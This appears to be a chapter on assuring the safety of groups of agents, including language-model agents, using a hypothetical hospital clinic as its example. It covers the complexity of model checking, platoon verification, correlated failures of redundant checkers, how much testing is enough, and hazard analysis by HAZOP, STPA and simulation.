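Checking a group is difficult because the product can be exponentially larger than the descriptions of the agents. Kupferman and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of the group's components. This means it is at least as hard as every other problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input and no limit on time.

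The proof shows that a group of very simple agents can imitate any computer with limited memory. Each agent represents one memory cell, storing its symbol and whether the computer is currently reading it. Neighbouring agents share an action when the computer moves from one cell to the next. The group can then reach a certain state exactly when the computer accepts its input. A fast method for checking this in every group would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

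The checker does not have to store the whole product, so the memory it needs grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the number of joint states. For 10²⁰ joint states, this square is about 4,400 (using logarithms to base 2), although the running time can still be enormous.

These results describe the worst case. The shared actions of the referral protocol ruled out 12 of its 16 joint states, and other groups whose agents mostly wait for one another may also have far fewer possible joint states. Checking the clinic may therefore still be fast, even though the theorem gives good reason to doubt that any tool will be fast on every group.

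### What some of the agents can force

Besides what could happen, an assessor may want to know what some of the agents could deliberately bring about. For example, could an attacker who controlled the interviewer and the prescriber disclose a patient's record whatever the diagnostician did? Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express such questions. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in team A have a joint strategy that makes φ true whatever the others do.

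If every agent can see the whole state, the original methods for ATL take time proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula, according to *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (2008). But the number of transitions can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with four actions each have 4⁵ = 1,024 joint actions in a single state. The same paper proves that the problem is harder when time is measured against the size of a compact description of the model instead of a full list of transitions.

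Agents in a real group seldom see the whole state. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) proves that no algorithm can answer every ATL question about agents that see only part of the state (imperfect information) but can base each action on everything they have seen so far (perfect recall). Researchers had already cited this result for years, based on unpublished work.

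The proof turns any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with an endless tape, into a game where two agents cooperate against a third. An agent must act the same way after any two histories that look the same to it. Dima and Ţiplea chose which histories look the same to each agent so that the agents pass information from one tape cell to the next, as the machine would. The two agents can avoid an error state forever exactly when the machine never halts. No procedure can determine for every machine whether it halts, so none can determine for every game whether the two agents can succeed.

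The game has only finitely many states, but the agents see only part of the state and have unlimited memory, and this combination causes the difficulty. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) point out in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* that researchers have often restored decidability by studying agents without memory. Such an agent has only finitely many strategies. If it can distinguish ten situations and has three actions in each, it has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 strategies, and a computer can try them all. Even so, three such agents have about 200 trillion combinations of strategies.

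Berthon and colleagues also proved that agents can keep their perfect recall if their observations form a hierarchy, in which each agent sees everything the next one sees. The clinic would not have this structure if only the interviewer heard the patient and only the prescriber saw the pharmacy's stock.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* treats the undecidable case as the realistic one for language-model agents, because they cannot see one another's reasoning. That is a fair description of the agents, but instead of asking what they could force, a hospital can often ask whether any sequence of actions would disclose a record. For a finite model, a computer can always answer this in principle, and if no sequence discloses a record, no team can force a disclosure. This test is stricter, so it might reject a clinic where a disclosure would require help from an agent that never gives it.

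### Vehicle platoons

*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) applied model checking to cooperating agents that control vehicles. In a platoon, a professional driver drives the leading vehicle and the others follow it automatically. A vehicle that wants to join in the middle asks the leader, which tells another vehicle to widen its gap from about 5 metres to about 17. Once the gap is open, the leader agrees and the driver of the joining vehicle changes lane. The vehicle then controls its own speed, and takes over the steering when it is less than 20 metres from the vehicle in front.

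A belief-desire-intention agent in each vehicle decides when to take these steps. This means that the agent's program explicitly stores its beliefs, its goals and the tasks it is carrying out. It also has a list of plans, each with conditions for using it. For example, if the agent has the goal of joining, believes that the leader has agreed and does not yet believe that the vehicle has changed lane, it can start the lane change and wait for confirmation.

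This structure helps a certifier who needs to know why a system acted as it did. *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that breaks the speed limit. The car might have a false belief about the limit, or it might have judged that speeding was the only way to avoid an accident. An engineer can state and check a property that distinguishes these cases only if the program represents its reasons for acting.

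Kamali and colleagues divided the platoon into three parts:

| Part | Method | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions of one vehicle's agent | AJPF, a model checker for agent programs, run on the program itself | About 12 hours |
| Timing and coordination of a leader and three other vehicles | Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks, run on a simplified model | Under 3 seconds |
| Control of speed, steering and distance | Control theory, with tests in a driving simulator and on outdoor rovers | No model checking |

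AJPF checked the same code that drove the vehicles in the simulator, so nobody had to trust a separate description of the agent. But it had to try every combination of beliefs and messages, so it was far too slow for the whole platoon. The Uppaal model left out the agents' internal reasoning and kept only their messages and commands. With it, the researchers proved that a vehicle receives permission to join only after another has opened the gap, and that a completed join takes between 50 and 90 seconds.

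They also proved that one can combine the results from the two checkers. When they checked a single agent, they replaced its surroundings with a looser model that allowed everything the real surroundings could do, and more. For example, a message that really arrives within three seconds might arrive at any later time in the looser model. If the agent behaves correctly in everything the looser model allows, it also behaves correctly in its real surroundings. The timing results carry over as well, provided that the agents' reasoning takes no noticeable time.

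The properties need careful reading, because a difference that is easy to miss in a formula could matter a great deal on a motorway. Under one formula, a vehicle that never believes it has the leader's agreement never starts to change lane. A vehicle that changed lane a second before the agreement arrived would satisfy this formula, because it eventually received the agreement. Kamali and colleagues also give a stronger version, in which the vehicle does not change lane unless it already believes it has the agreement. This version excludes the early lane change.

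The proof covers orderly joining and leaving. Its largest gap is communication failure, one of the situations in which a platoon most needs a safe response. The researchers had planned one procedure to keep the platoon safe when messages arrive late and another to break it up when the delay is too serious. AJPF could not verify any property with these procedures included, so the researchers left both out of the verified program. They also assumed that the leader handles one request at a time.

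Later papers reused parts of this work. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) kept the agent program with minor changes and did not re-verify the earlier platooning properties. Skipping that step saves many hours of checking, but it is justified only if the changes cannot affect those properties. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) used the same programming language and checker for an agent controlling a single vehicle.

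### Language-model agents

A language-model agent has no programmed list of plans for a tool like AJPF to examine. Its next action depends on a very large neural network and the whole text of its conversation. Researchers therefore usually check something outside the model, such as a plan it has written or the workflow it must follow.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on how to specify, verify and enforce the safety of LLM agents. Only two verified multi-agent systems, and both reduced the group to a single automaton (a machine with a finite list of states). One checked how a language model had divided manufacturing tasks among robots. The other, AgentVerify, represented the language model as a component that might choose any permitted action at any step. There may be more multi-agent studies, because a repeated search in September 2026 found 11 relevant studies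 that the review had missed.

The review criticises both studies for not treating the group as separate agents acting at the same time. A single automaton is not a mistake in itself, since the product of the referral protocol is also one, but it matters how the engineer obtained it. An automaton that a checker builds from separate models of the agents includes every order in which they can act, whereas one that a person draws directly includes only the orders that person thought of, which are the least likely to cause a surprise.

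Because AgentVerify assumes the language model may choose any permitted action, a proof that a prohibition always holds does not depend on how well the model reasons. The proof would still hold for a different model with the same permitted actions. But engineers cannot prove in this way that anything useful will happen, because the model may never choose a helpful action. The failed decision in the referral protocol is an example of this problem.

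Size also limits verification. According to the review, systems that verify plans can handle between 5 and 30 actions, while a long software task may take hundreds. The tool AgentProof checked workflow graphs with up to 5,000 steps in less than a second, and it found that 55 per cent of 18 workflows violated a rule requiring human approval. But it needs the complete graph in advance, and many language-model agents decide what to do as they go.

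Someone also has to translate the safety requirements from ordinary language into formulas. In a test cited by the review, OpenAI's GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Its translations were grammatically correct in 96.1 per cent of cases but had the correct meaning in only 24.8 per cent. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2 per cent. In a separate test with temporal logic, the tool nl2spec translated 44.4 per cent of requirements correctly without help and 86.1 per cent when a person helped resolve ambiguities.

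These figures are probably too low for today's models. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the nl2spec test from 2023, and agents have since written a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The review rates confidence in the planning figures as very low because they come from a single benchmark. But even a better translator's output would be hard to check. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and any mathematician can confirm that the formal version has the right meaning. A hospital's rules about allergies fill many pages, contain exceptions and use terms on which doctors disagree, and nobody has a correct formal version to compare the translation with. Written standards present the same difficulty, and Fisher and colleagues reported in 2020 that nobody could automatically turn them into specifications that a tool can check.

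A wrong formula can be worse than none, because the checker will report no violations and the assessor may take this as evidence of safety. Even with the right rules, a safeguard that blocks individual unsafe actions may not make the whole task safe, because the agent may find another unsafe way to finish it.

### From the model to the deployed group

The Edinburgh lecture divides a group of agents into four parts: the protocol for the dialogue, the software that carries messages, the software that encodes and decodes them on each platform, and the decision procedures of each agent. Different people may build these parts at different times. The lecture proposes sending the protocol along with each message, so that an agent can follow it without learning it beforehand. All the agents then work from the protocol that the engineer checked, and the engineer can reuse the proof for other groups.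 But the proof covers only the protocol, so the hospital needs separate evidence that the network does not lose or duplicate messages, that every platform decodes them correctly and that the agents' decisions succeed.

A proof about how an agent acts on its beliefs also does not show that those beliefs are true. In the platoon, AJPF checked what a vehicle does when it believes that the leader has agreed. A forged message or a faulty receiver could create that belief without any agreement, and the vehicle would then change lane while still satisfying the proved property. Similarly, a proof that the prescriber waits for an allergy list marked complete does not show that the list is complete.

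The model may also differ from the program. Kamali and colleagues built their Uppaal model by hand, then wrote formulas describing its behaviour and checked them on the real agent code. This is a good way to find mismatches, although it can miss behaviour that the formulas do not describe. Engineers can test whether a language model stays within the behaviour they have assumed, but they cannot search its program as they can agent code. It is safer to enforce the assumption from outside, for instance by restricting what the prescriber can send.

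Some assumptions are impossible to enforce. No permission setting can make a language model always produce a usable diagnosis, so the assumption behind the referral proof is false in the deployed clinic. If the diagnostician failed once in 1,000 requests and the clinic received 200 requests a day, about one patient every five days would never receive a diagnosis, even though the proof contained no error. The engineer could still prove that every request leads to a diagnosis unless the diagnostician fails. To decide whether this weaker guarantee is acceptable, the hospital would need to know how often the diagnostician fails.

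## Estimating how often a group will fail

If the hospital knows that the diagnostician fails once in 1,000 requests, it still needs to know which combinations of failures matter and how often they happen together before it can estimate how often the whole clinic will fail.

### Chains and redundancy

Suppose the interviewer, the diagnostician and the prescriber form a chain, so a patient gets the right treatment only if all three do their jobs correctly, and each does so for 99 per cent of patients. The three failure rates add up to 3 per cent, so the clinic succeeds for at least 97 per cent of patients. If the failures are independent, meaning that one agent's failure doesn't change the probability of another's, the success rate is 0.99³, or 97.03 per cent. If all three agents always fail on the same patients, it is 99 per cent.

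In a redundant structure, several components do the same job, and the group succeeds if any one of them does. Suppose the hospital adds two checkers that look for orders conflicting with an allergy, and each misses 1 per cent of dangerous orders. The table compares the two structures.

| When the failures happen | Chain: all three stages work | Redundancy: both checkers miss |
|---|---|---|
| Never together | 97% | 0% |
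| Independently | 97.03% | 0.01% |
| Always together | 99% | 1% |

Shared faults lower the chain's failure rate, because they concentrate the failures on fewer patients, but they make the second checker useless. An assessor who knows nothing about the correlation can assume the worst for the chain and overestimate its failure rate by at most a factor of three, since the rate must lie between 1 and 3 per cent. The correlation matters more for the checkers, because both will miss a hundred times as often if their misses always coincide as they would if the misses were independent.

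Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between. If the checkers miss with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers each miss 1 per cent of dangerous orders, and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, then 0.31 per cent of dangerous orders get past both. This is 31 times the rate for independent checkers. Even a correlation of 0.01 doubles the independent rate.

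Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail at once for the same reason. The two checkers might run on the same language model, for example, or both read the interviewer's summary. If that summary omits the allergy in 0.5 per cent of dangerous orders, both checkers will miss at least that share, and adding more checkers that read the same summary would not lower that minimum.

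### Probabilistic contracts

A language model cannot be guaranteed to always meet its contract, so a probabilistic contract states how likely it is to do so. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem and colleagues combine such contracts for a robot in a care home. A caregiver tells the robot to visit three rooms, check whether the residents have drunk enough and bring water if necessary. The first layer of safeguards checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the home's policies. The second checks whether the surroundings are within the operating conditions, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is taking place. The third controls the robot's movements to prevent collisions and excessive force.

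Let U, O and F mean that these three layers keep their guarantees. By the chain rule of probability,

P(U and O and F) = P(U) × P(O | U) × P(F | U and O),

where the bar means "given that". This holds whatever the correlations, because each factor already takes the earlier outcomes into account. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, the robot is safe 85.7 per cent of the time. Taken over all plans, including those that the first layer should have stopped, the second and third layers succeed only 90 and 92 per cent of the time. Multiplying 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 as if the layers were independent would give 78.7 per cent, and without any assumption about correlation the three rates guarantee only 77 per cent.

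Each layer guards against a different danger, so all of them must work and none is a backup for another. If the second layer's success rate fell to 75 per cent, the guaranteed minimum would fall from 77 to 62 per cent. Raising the other two layers' success rates to 99 per cent would bring the minimum back up to only 73 per cent.

The example also shows how easily such estimates go wrong. Bensalem and colleagues calculate a second exact success rate, 82.6 per cent, by assuming that each pair of layers fails together 2 per cent of the time and all three fail together 0.4 per cent of the time. Two exact formulas cannot give different answers for the same robot, so the assumed figures must contradict one another. If the first two layers fail together 2 per cent of the time, P(O | U) is 0.916, not 0.94. The paper also mistakes a maximum for a minimum. It adds the three pairwise rates to the 77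 per cent minimum and presents the result, 83 per cent, as a better minimum, but this sum counts the cases where all three layers fail as successes, so the exact figure is lower.

Under the chain rule, the hospital has to measure the prescriber's success rate on correct histories that the interviewer wrote, since a prescriber that does well on textbook cases might do worse on these.

Bensalem and colleagues leave groups of agents as an open problem. Their first layer can confirm that an authorised person gave an instruction, but its guarantee does not cover messages from other agents. Another agent could pass on a faulty instruction, or a selection of true facts that leads to a false conclusion, without any single message looking malicious. They suggest adding a layer to trace every instruction back to a verified person. The calculation would also have to include the correlation between agents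 that share infrastructure. Even for one agent, they know of no adequate way to estimate the factors in the calculation, because each step depends on the conversation so far and the uncertainty grows with every contract in the chain.

When the correlation is unknown, an engineer can assume the worst case. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this while an agent is running. In the paper's example, an agent wants to send text based on two messages to an outside service. A classifier gives a 45 per cent probability that one message contains protected information and 25 per cent for the other, so a rule that blocks only messages above 50 per cent would let both through. The probability that at least one contains protected information is 59 per cent if the two are independent, but could be as high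 as 70 per cent if they are not. The method computes such upper limits over long sequences of actions.

This caution raises the estimated failure rate only slightly for a chain. For two checkers, however, the worst case is the miss rate of the better one, so the hospital cannot claim any credit for the second in its safety case without evidence of how often the two fail together.

### Separately written programs

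Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the answer most programs give. The usual reliability calculation assumes the programs fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Working separately, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

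Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line when the angle they form is zero as well as 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge, since they had used an earlier experiment to remove ambiguities from the specification. Programs from different universities often failed together, so having the same teachers cannot fully explain the shared failures.

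Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper covered one small program and concluded that redundancy might help less than the theory predicts, not that it never works.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why separate development is not enough. Some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure is a sign that the input is hard and that another program may fail on it too. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. Two programs whose authors never met both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

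P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 2 per cent of dangerous orders involve an unusual history, and each checker has a 50 per cent chance of missing one of these and always catches the rest. Each checker then misses 1 per cent of dangerous orders, but both miss the same order in 0.5 per cent of cases, 50 times the rate predicted for independent checkers.

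*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 ways, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. Many of these failures came from especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

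Redundancy still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 times in the million tests, while a majority vote among three failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. But if failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed less than once. A hospital that used such a vote could reasonably expect fewer failures, but if it assumed independence when calculating the failure rate, its estimate could be too low by a factor of more than a hundred.

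### Language models that make the same mistake

When two models fail on the same question, they often give the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers would not reveal the error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that agreement on wrong answers was especially high between accurate models and between models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, although for 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one model was right. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

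Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With φ at 0.391, the nine were worth 2.18, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict less than one. Some of these items may have had no clear answer, since the standard was the majority opinion of 100 people who often disagreed. But the result was similar on a task with only two possible answers, where the panel was right 89 per cent of the time.

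An assessor also cannot use the correlations between pairs to calculate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026) proves this for three or more models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* For example, suppose three checkers each miss half of all errors, and the misses of any two are independent. The share of errors that all three miss could be an eighth, a quarter or zero, and testing the checkers two at a time could not distinguish these cases.

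Chen also tested 67 models on a set of mathematics problems, and all 67 failed together on 5.2 per cent of the problems. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent or less. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems. A few of these may have had faulty answer keys, in which case the models did not fail on them.

Buying checkers from different developers, a popular remedy, may achieve little. Gorbett and colleagues examined 15 models and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed, falling from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one way of reading the models' internal states and rising from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another. If two checkers each missed 1 per cent of dangerous orders, the same drop in correlation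 would reduce the share both missed from 0.37 to 0.27 per cent, still about 27 times the rate expected if they erred independently.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An assessor asks each checker separately about a claim and its opposite. A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so if two checkers accept both, they share an error. In one of their examples, two checkers share 10 errors over 100 pairs of claims. The test finds the six errors where both checkers accept both claims, but misses the four where both accept the false claim and reject the true one.

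Most of these studies used questions that models often got wrong, so their correlations may not apply to a checker that errs once in 10,000 cases. The 1986 programs suggest that very reliable components can share failures too. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, conclude that diverse components almost certainly make a system more reliable, but that the size of the improvement is very hard to establish. The hospital should add a second checker, preferably one that works differently, such as the program that searches the transcript for drug names, but it should be much more cautious about multiplying the two miss rates in its safety case.

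### How many tests are enough

The hospital could avoid these calculations by testing the whole clinic and counting the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in N independent trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/N, so N trials without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/N.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at 200 patients a day |
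|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 15 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 4.1 years |

A single failure would raise the last requirement to about 474,000 trials. Testing on simulated patients would be faster, but the result would apply to the clinic only if those patients resembled real ones, including in how often they had rare conditions.

Redundancy does not by itself reduce the amount of testing needed. If two checkers failed independently, the hospital could establish that they jointly miss fewer than 1 in 100,000 dangerous orders by showing that each misses fewer than 1 in 316, which takes about 950 orders per checker. Without independence, it has to test the pair together on about 300,000. Butler and Finelli raise the same objection to N-version programming in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*,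 arguing that no feasible experiment can show that the versions fail independently at very low failure rates.

Aviation shows how far testing can fall short. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is not an absurd demand, because a system that only just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They then ask what an assessor who starts with no opinion about a program should believe after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it survives another t hours is

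t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one. To have an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the assessor would first have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Finding and fixing faults does not close this gap, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up early and each later repair improves the program less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, almost twelve times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. A developer's good record adds only a little confidence. If ten earlier projects had all met their targets and the assessor had no other information, the probability that the next one would succeed would be 11/12.

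Littlewood and Strigini accept that some complex systems, such as the American telephone network of the 1980s, turn out to be extremely reliable, but they argue that nobody can demonstrate this before many copies have been in use for years. Strong evidence of other kinds, such as a proof about a small program, can justify more confidence than tests alone, but most of that confidence then has to come from the other evidence. They also note that people are unreliable at some tasks, where a moderately dependable machine may already reduce the risk. The hospital should therefore decide how safe the clinic needs to be before concluding that nobody can show it is safe enough.

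### Why groups need even more tests

The 3/N rule requires independent trials, and a group that keeps running does not provide them, because one agent's mistake can stay in a shared record and affect later patients. Suppose the hospital tests 300,000 patients in batches of 100, with the agents sharing a record within each batch. If the correlation between outcomes in the same batch is 0.1, each batch is worth about nine independent trials under Kohli's formula. The 300,000 patients are then worth about 27,500 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to roughly 1 in 9,000. The hospital could make the trials independent by clearing the agents' memory after every patient, but the results would then apply only to a clinic that also cleared it after every patient in daily use.

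The number of possible teams is another obstacle. Choosing from 20 types of agent gives 15,504 teams of five, without counting the different ways to arrange which agent reports to which. Testing each team on 300,000 patients would take more than 4.6 billion trials. Testing all 190 pairs of agents would take far fewer trials, but Chen's proof shows that results for pairs cannot determine how often a larger group fails together.

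Assigning each test patient to a random team would not solve the hospital's problem either, because it would measure only the average failure rate over all the teams. That average could be 1 in 100,000 even if one team failed on 15 per cent of its patients, provided the others never failed. A closed clinic can avoid this by fixing its team and testing only that one, although it would need new evidence after any change of model. In an open group, a patient may get a team that nobody has tested.

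Testing the agents and their safeguard separately may not reduce the number of patients needed, because it can take many patients to collect enough of the agents' mistakes to test the safeguard. To show that dangerous orders reach at most 1 patient in 100,000, the hospital could show that the agents write a dangerous order for at most 1 patient in 100, and that the checking program misses at most 1 in 1,000 of those orders. The first claim would take about 300 patients to support, and the second about 3,000 dangerous orders. But if the agents write a dangerous order once per 100 patients, collecting 3,000 of them would take 300,000 patients, as many as testing the agents and the checking program together.

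The hospital can save time by writing 3,000 dangerous orders itself and seeing whether the checking program stops them. This is a good test only if the planted orders resemble the mistakes the group would really make, so the hospital first has to find out how the group can go wrong.

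## Finding hazards by analysis and simulation of the whole group

Engineers traditionally examine a system's components to find how the system can go wrong. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they list the ways each component can fail and work out what each failure would do to the system. To build a fault tree, they work backwards from a hazard, such as a penicillin order for an allergic patient, to the component failures that could cause it.

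These methods are good at finding hazards that begin with a broken part, but they can miss hazards that arise when every agent works as specified. If the patient remembers an allergy just after the prescriber has read the history, no agent has failed, so an engineer listing failures has no reason to record it. Safety engineers at the University of York studied this problem in systems of systems, which are large groups of separate systems such as networked military units. *Engineering Safety-Critical Complex Systems* (Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly, 2008) points out that normal behaviour by every member of such a group may be enough to cause an accident.

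Even when a component fails, the consequences may depend on the rest of the group. In one example, a reconnaissance aircraft mistakes a civilian car for an enemy tank. What happens to the car depends on what the other units can do, which procedures they follow and whether their crews expect to meet the enemy.

A safety case leaves out any hazard that nobody has found, so its estimate of the total risk may be far too low. Rae and Alexander (2011) observe in *Is the "System of Systems" a Useful Concept for Hazard Analysis?* that no deterministic method exists for finding all of a system's hazards. Engineers can sometimes tell that a list of hazards is incomplete, though. Alexander and colleagues listed eight kinds of accident and seven hazards for artificial platelets, a proposed treatment to help wounds clot. One of the accidents was widespread clotting, which is usually fatal. None of the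 seven hazards could lead to it, so at least one hazard was missing.

### Faults in the messages

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which engineers often use for chemical plants, a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each flow in a diagram of the plant. Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat, in *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, combined HAZOP with fault trees to study machines that work together in a quarry. For a group of agents, the team can treat each message as a flow and ask what would happen if it were missing, late, wrong or duplicated.

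Suppose the clinic already uses the improved contracts, so the prescriber orders a drug only after the interviewer has marked the allergy list complete. If the patient remembers another allergy later, the interviewer sends a correction. The analysis might look like this:

| Message | Missing | Late | Wrong | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed allergy list | The patient waits without treatment | Treatment starts late | The list omits an allergy or belongs to another patient | An old copy arrives after a correction and replaces it |
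| Correction to the list | The prescriber relies on the old list | The prescriber orders penicillin before the correction arrives | The correction removes a real allergy | No harm, because adding an allergy twice changes nothing |
| Diagnosis | The patient waits without treatment | The illness has changed by the time the prescriber acts | The prescriber orders a drug for the wrong illness | The prescriber orders the same drug twice |
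| Drug order | The pharmacy dispenses nothing | Another doctor has meanwhile prescribed a drug that interacts with this one | The pharmacy dispenses the wrong drug or dose, or supplies the wrong patient | The patient receives a double supply |

Many of these entries lead to the same few hazards:

- An order conflicts with a known allergy.
- A patient waits indefinitely for treatment.
- A patient has twice the intended supply of a drug.
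- A patient has a drug meant for someone else.
- A patient has a drug for an illness that is not present.
- A patient has two drugs that interact dangerously.

Some of the causes can occur when no agent is faulty. Suppose the prescriber resends any order that the pharmacy has not acknowledged within a minute, and on a busy day the pharmacy takes two minutes. Both agents follow their rules, but the patient receives a double supply. The hospital could number the orders and have the pharmacy ignore any repeated number. But if the prescriber receives the same diagnosis twice, it may write two orders with different numbers, so the pharmacy also needs to know which diagnosis each order belongs to.

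The table covers one deviation at a time. Its 16 entries form 120 pairs and 560 sets of three, more than a team can discuss carefully. The word "wrong" can also mean many things when agents write to one another in prose.

### Unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from decisions instead of messages. Nancy Leveson describes it in *Engineering a Safer World*. It builds on an accident model that Leveson based on systems theory, in which accidents result from inadequate control as well as from broken parts. An analysis has four steps:

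1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who gives commands to whom and what feedback they receive.
3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe to withhold it, to give it, to give it too early, too late or out of order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Look for scenarios that would explain each unsafe action, such as a controller's false belief about the state of the system.

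If the command is "take penicillin", most of the questions in step 3 lead to hazards that the message table already covers, but the last question leads to a new one. Suppose the patient develops a rash on the third day of treatment. The treatment should stop, but no agent in the clinic checks on patients after the prescription, and the design has no message for cancelling a drug. A team working through the message table could easily overlook this hazard, because they would apply the word "missing" only to messages that the design contains.

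Step 4 includes cases where a controller acts sensibly on a false belief, as the air traffic controller did at Überlingen. But engineers may share the false belief if it is about the environment they expect the system to work in. Ireland, Innes and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation*, combine STPA with formal modelling and simulation to look for such assumptions. They have tried their approach only on a simple car door lock, as a proof of concept.

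### Searching for accidents by simulation

A simulation can try far more combinations than a team can discuss. Alexander and Kelly's method begins with a description of the group, its missions and the accidents that concern the engineers, such as collisions between aircraft. The engineers turn this into a program in which each agent senses its surroundings, communicates and acts. They also apply five guide words to the six parts of a general agent model to list the deviations each agent might show. At every stage, they check that the program still represents the original accidents and deviations.

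They then run the program with different combinations of deviations. Twenty possible deviations have 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. To reduce this number, the engineers give each deviation a probability and skip any combination whose joint probability is below a threshold. Alexander and colleagues use one in ten million per year, a figure from the nuclear industry. If the 20 deviations were independent and each had a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year, the engineers would run all the pairs but no larger combinations. That leaves 211 runs, including one with no deviations.

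This saving depends on assuming that the deviations are independent. If one faulty network could cause three deviations at once, that combination might be quite likely, and the engineers would miss it unless they gave it a higher probability. Engineers can also choose runs by searching for dangerous situations. Zou (2016), in *Supporting Validation of UAV Sense-and-Avoid Algorithms*, used evolutionary search to find situations that collision-avoidance programs for drones handle badly. In such a search, the computer keeps the runs that came closest to an accident, varies them slightly and runs the new versions.

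After a simulated accident, the engineers have to find its cause in a very long log. Alexander and Kelly do this in two stages. First, a program that learns decision trees compares all the runs and produces readable rules, such as "aircraft 1 collides with aircraft 2 when aircraft 1 loses radio contact". *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning* (Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly, 2006) illustrates this with a military system of systems.

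Such a rule links a deviation to an accident but doesn't show what happened in between. In the second stage, a tracing tool works backwards from the accident through one run, using a stored list of possible causes. In the clinic, it might trace a penicillin order to the prescriber's use of an old allergy list, then to a delayed correction, and finally to a patient who remembered the allergy after the interview.

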